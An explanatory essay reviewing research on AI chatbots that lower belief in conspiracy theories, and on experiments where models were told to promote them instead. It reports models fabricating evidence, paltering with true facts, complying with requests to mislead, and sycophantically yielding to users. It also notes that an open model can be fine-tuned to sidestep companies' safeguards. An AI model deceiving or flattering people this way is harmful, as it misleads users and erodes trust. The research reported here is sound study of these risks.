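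In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the dialogue's effect did not shrink significantly as more of a participant's friends and family agreed with the theory, even though friends who share a belief might supply arguments for it and make it harder to give up. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, belief still fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The single message worked less well for people with like-minded friends, so they may need the chance to raise objections. However, the difference between the two formats in this respect was not significant.

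Having heard counterarguments before made no clear difference to how well the dialogue worked. This is a little surprising, since familiar evidence should be less persuasive than new evidence. The researchers suggest that people mostly encounter generic rebuttals, whereas the AI answers their own reasons in detail. The dialogue was less effective for people who said the arguments they had heard were weak. It reduced belief by about 9.4 points for people whose agreement with this was one standard deviation above average, and by 16.4 points for those one standard deviation below. People who called the arguments weak may be dismissing good ones, or they may hold theories that are harder to refute.

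### Do the results refute the needs-based view?

In 2024, Costello and colleagues concluded that many believers can change their views when they see sufficiently compelling evidence. *Just the Facts* goes further and calls the results "difficult to square with a strong-form motivated-reasoning account". Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards the conclusion one wants.

The researchers explain conspiracy beliefs more simply. Costello says in American University's *3 Minutes on Conspiracy Theories* that conspiracy theories are "just descriptive claims about the world", which people accept because they think the evidence supports them. Pennycook puts more emphasis on a failure to think. The host of Preposterous Universe's *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025) summarises his view as saying that false beliefs come more from "unthinkingness" than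 from motivated reasoning.

The experiments count strongly against the view that believers simply ignore evidence. In the second experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group even among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world. The reduction was 14.7 points for everyone else, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

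But most believers did not switch sides. Of the 324 people in that experiment who began above the midpoint and had the standard dialogue, 75 (23%) ended below it. This could be motivated resistance, but it could also be reasonable. Someone who has read about the Kennedy assassination for years has little reason to abandon their view after a few minutes with a chatbot, and a fall from 90 to 70 may be a fair response to what they have learned.

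Defenders of the needs-based view can reply that it is mainly about why conspiracy theories appeal to people, which DebunkBot does not test. In *Engaging with Conspiracy Believers* (2024), Douglas et al. write that these beliefs "appeal to people with unmet psychological needs" and that there is little research on how to engage with believers.

A stronger reply is that motivated reasoners need evidence too. An interview in Nautilus describes them as people who "seek out evidence and arguments" for the view they prefer. Someone who wants to believe that the moon landing was staged still needs a case they find respectable. If the AI refutes that case, their belief should fall even though they still want to believe. On this account, they would then look for new arguments, and their belief should gradually return. Belief did not return over two months in the 2024 study, but it partly returned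 after the conversations about antisemitic theories.

According to the same interview, people engaged in motivated reasoning never feel that they are. If so, participants who credit the AI's facts may be sincere but wrong about what had sustained their belief.

Other theorists think that people express conspiracy theories partly to show loyalty to a group. On that view, people can back down most easily in an anonymous survey, because no one from the group is watching. Costello and colleagues accept that their experiments separate people from the networks that may reinforce their beliefs. They answer that the dialogue worked even when most of a participant's friends agreed with the theory. But participants did not have to disagree with those friends in person during the experiment.

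The choice of theories may also make believers' reasoning look less motivated than it is. The most common identifiable subjects in *Just the Facts* were the Kennedy assassination, aliens, September 11 and the moon landing. Only 46 people in the researchers' topic analysis discussed election fraud, where political loyalty should matter more. However, Rabb and colleagues found a large immediate effect on belief in antisemitic theories, which are closely tied to group identity.

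The best experimental support for the motivational account comes from research on topics other than conspiracy theories. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read the strongest warning of partisan bias wrote and argued more, instead of losing interest. They note that this fits theories in which political conflict motivates people to defend their side. The result is not conclusive, because an impartial reader might also argue harder with a source they had reason to distrust.

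The findings are strong enough to reject the claim that facts cannot move believers, but psychological needs and group loyalties may still attract people to conspiracy theories or slow their change of mind. To separate the effects of motive and evidence, researchers would have to vary both. For example, they could give everyone the same debunking dialogue but tell half of them beforehand that fellow believers would see their final rating.

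## The same method can spread false beliefs

When the DebunkBot results were published in 2024, AI was better known for spreading misinformation than for correcting it. Bonnefon and Bago (2024) noted in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-amplified misinformation among the world's most severe risks. They welcomed evidence that AI could also do good. Brewminate's *Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* reports that Gianluca Demartini, a data scientist at the University of Queensland, called DebunkBot the strongest intervention so far against conspiracy beliefs.

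MIT Sloan soon suggested building the method into search engines, so that people who look up a conspiracy theory would also get accurate information. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that the team had built bots for the social network Bluesky that check whether a post is accurate when someone tags them, and that versions for X and Facebook were coming soon. Other people reading the comments may also see the bot's reply. Rand gave no results for these bots.

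The researchers also warned in 2024 that AI might persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Their experiments could not show how well it would do this, because the AI only argued against conspiracy theories. If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, AI should be more persuasive when it defends the truth, which usually has better evidence. But if an argument only has to look well supported, an AI that is free to invent evidence might be just as persuasive when it defends a falsehood.

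### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75. Half then had a debunking dialogue, and the other half had one in which the AI argued that the theory was true, which the researchers call "bunking". An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

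In Study 1, the AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. From a starting point of about 55, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points on average and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o and found similar results. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Even with its safeguards, the model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97% of the bunking conversations, the same share as in Study 1.

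One participant in Study 2 suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o backed up the theory with fabricated evidence, and the participant's rating rose from 49 to 99. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10.

These experiments had no control group, because belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier studies. Random assignment still makes the comparison between bunking and debunking sound. In Study 1, the gap between the two groups grew by about 26 points. How much bunking raised belief and how much debunking lowered it is less certain, because some ratings might have changed without the conversations.

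In the first two studies, participants found the bunking AI less adversarial than the debunking AI and thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information. People who half believe a theory may enjoy hearing that they are right. However, the debunking AI got higher ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies, so it is unclear which one people prefer.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued. The trust that helps DebunkBot would therefore also help a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories. Political views and age were not reliably associated with how far people's beliefs shifted.

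### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. This truth constraint cut the effect of bunking by almost two thirds but left debunking about as effective as before.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
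|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard with truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

To count false claims, the researchers had an AI model with web access score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and they treated scores below 40 as false. This automated checker assessed 95,707 claims, whereas a human fact-checker assessed 128 for the 2024 study and found none false. Even when the AI was debunking under the truth constraint, the automated checker rated 4.0% of its claims false, though some of these ratings may be mistakes.

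Under the truth constraint, the AI did not really argue for the theory in 14.8% of the bunking conversations, and it often ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect largely to the AI's failure to argue its assigned side, but these figures imply that weaker persuasion accounts for roughly half of the difference.

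The comparison with Study 2 is not randomised. Study 3 used a separate sample, which was about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers did not register it in advance. But within Study 3 they randomly assigned people to bunking or debunking, and debunking was clearly more effective.

The bunking effect that remained probably comes largely from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a familiar argument about September 11 uses the fact that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel beams to suggest that the fires could not have brought down the towers. But as Rand explained to The Wall Street Journal, steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and a weakened structure can fail without melting.

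Under the truth constraint, the AI still made a little under one false claim per conversation on average. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, bunking raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. A safeguard that checks claims one at a time would therefore miss a lot of misleading persuasion.

### Where debunking has an advantage

Although the average effects were similar in the first two studies, debunking produced more large changes of mind. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Part of this difference may come from the scale. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, just as nobody who started below 40 could fall that far. The average starting point was 55, so more people were probably too high to rise by 40 points than too low to fall by 40.

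Corrections also more than reversed the effect of bunking. Before the bunking group left, the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them, and a fresh copy of the model rebutted the earlier false claims. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points below.

The conditions for correction were unusually good, because it came straight after the deception and the correcting AI had the full conversation and the instructions that produced it. Someone misled at home would probably get no such correction. Because the researchers corrected everyone before they left, the experiments cannot show how long a belief created by bunking would last.

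Study 4 tested whether the conversations change what people say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and said how likely they were to share each one. After debunking, the percentage of participants willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking had much less effect. Even with the two models that increased sharing most, the percentage willing to post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

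Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. That would favor debunking bots on social media. However, nobody in the experiment posted anything, and people may be less careful among friends who already accept the theory.

### Which models refuse to mislead

Study 4 also compared four newer models with their default safeguards. As in the first two studies, the instructions allowed them to invent evidence.

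| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory when told to | Average change in belief after bunking (points) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, so belief fell. The other three models mostly complied, and could raise or lower belief. When told to debunk, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

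OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost always complied when told to mislead, so a company can evidently build a model that behaves very differently from its predecessor. The results for Claude, Grok and Gemini show that more capable models do not automatically have such safeguards. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did, although its share of false claims was about half as large, which again suggests that bunking does not depend on constant lying.

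Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models. The closest test is in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 ordinary questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

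The AI summaries in search engines did worse, and those from Microsoft Bing failed to debunk the stories most of the time. A debunking AI built into search results would have to do better. NPR tested chatbots under their normal instructions, so the results do not show how the same models would behave if an operator told them to mislead.

### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Most of the theories in these experiments were false, so it was hard to argue for them accurately. Political opinions are a different test because people can usually find true facts that support either side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults.

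The most effective strategy was to give people plenty of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. This fits the evidence from DebunkBot that its effect comes mostly from relevant facts and reasoning. Giving a model details about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

The same instruction made some models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

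The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims was also not linked to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain stressed the same point. The errors look like a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

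This seems to conflict with the finding that the truth constraint made bunking much weaker. The likely explanation is that someone arguing about taxes or immigration has many true facts to choose from, while few support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found a similar problem with accuracy when AI models promoted candidates. They ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They reported that the conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do, and that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

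In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Such instructions are limited by how well a model can distinguish true claims from false ones, and Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge.

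It is also unclear how far these effects would carry over to a real campaign. The participants were in a controlled experiment and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Objections to using AI to correct beliefs

The most basic objection is that whoever writes the chatbot's instructions chooses which beliefs it attacks, so a government could use the same method against accurate reports of its own crimes. Federico Germani, a disinformation researcher at the University of Zurich, told Brewminate that human oversight was crucial for AI to fight disinformation without backfiring.

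Telling people that the AI was meant to persuade them did not clearly weaken its effect, so DebunkBot's defenders can reply that its purpose need not be secret. This helps make a debunking bot legitimate, but it also means that disclosure offers little protection against a malicious one. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* similarly reports that political messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human one.

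Refusals like GPT-5.2's offer more protection, but only to people using that model. Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Someone determined to spread a conspiracy theory could use such a model to avoid the big companies' safeguards.

Another objection is that some conspiracy theories are true. Bittel says that DebunkBot does not argue against claims that are provably true, but the original instructions contained no such exception. The 2024 data also include too few true theories to show how the dialogues affect belief in them. Theories that nobody can yet prove or rule out are harder cases, because a bot that always argues against them will sometimes be wrong. It could also mislead people with true statements in defence of an official account, just as it can in favour of a conspiracy theory.

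A better design would have the AI choose its side based on the evidence. The Bluesky bots already come closer to this, because their task is to assess whether a post is accurate. This design may be about as effective, since in *Just the Facts* an AI that aimed to inform people changed their minds as much as one that aimed to persuade them. An AI designed this way would still make mistakes, especially about recent events, but its operator would not have chosen the answer in advance.

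Even a reliable bot can't help people who won't talk to it. Axios wrote in *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that it was unclear how practical the intervention was, and most visitors to DebunkBot's website left without finishing a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about political persuasion, because the long, information-heavy conversations that work best may also be the ones people are least willing to have.

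The researchers suggest taking the bot to believers. It could reply to posts on social media, so that nobody has to visit a special website, and Rand suggests that people open DebunkBot on their phone while talking to a friend who believes a conspiracy theory. This seems plausible because a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue in *Just the Facts*. But those readers were paid to read a private message, while someone corrected in public may be embarrassed and want to defend their post.

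Low uptake would limit a purpose-built bunking bot too. It matters less for the chatbots people already use every day, which may mislead them through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) attributes sycophancy partly to training on human feedback, which can teach models to put being helpful ahead of being accurate. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial chatbots mostly give good information, but that it was unclear how far they would correct users instead of "saying you're great".

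How often chatbots give in to users depends heavily on the test. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes another in which Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after subtle prompting, while Claude resisted best. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change when researchers pushed back, usually at the first objection.

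This is less of a problem for DebunkBot, which is instructed to keep arguing against the theory. In the bunking experiments, GPT-4o tried to debunk the theory in at least 98% of the conversations where that was its task. But a believer who finds DebunkBot annoying can easily look for an ordinary chatbot that agrees with them.

Checking the AI's claims can help, but people have to choose to do it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was conversational, even when it suggested that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, which nearly half did when the button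 was available.
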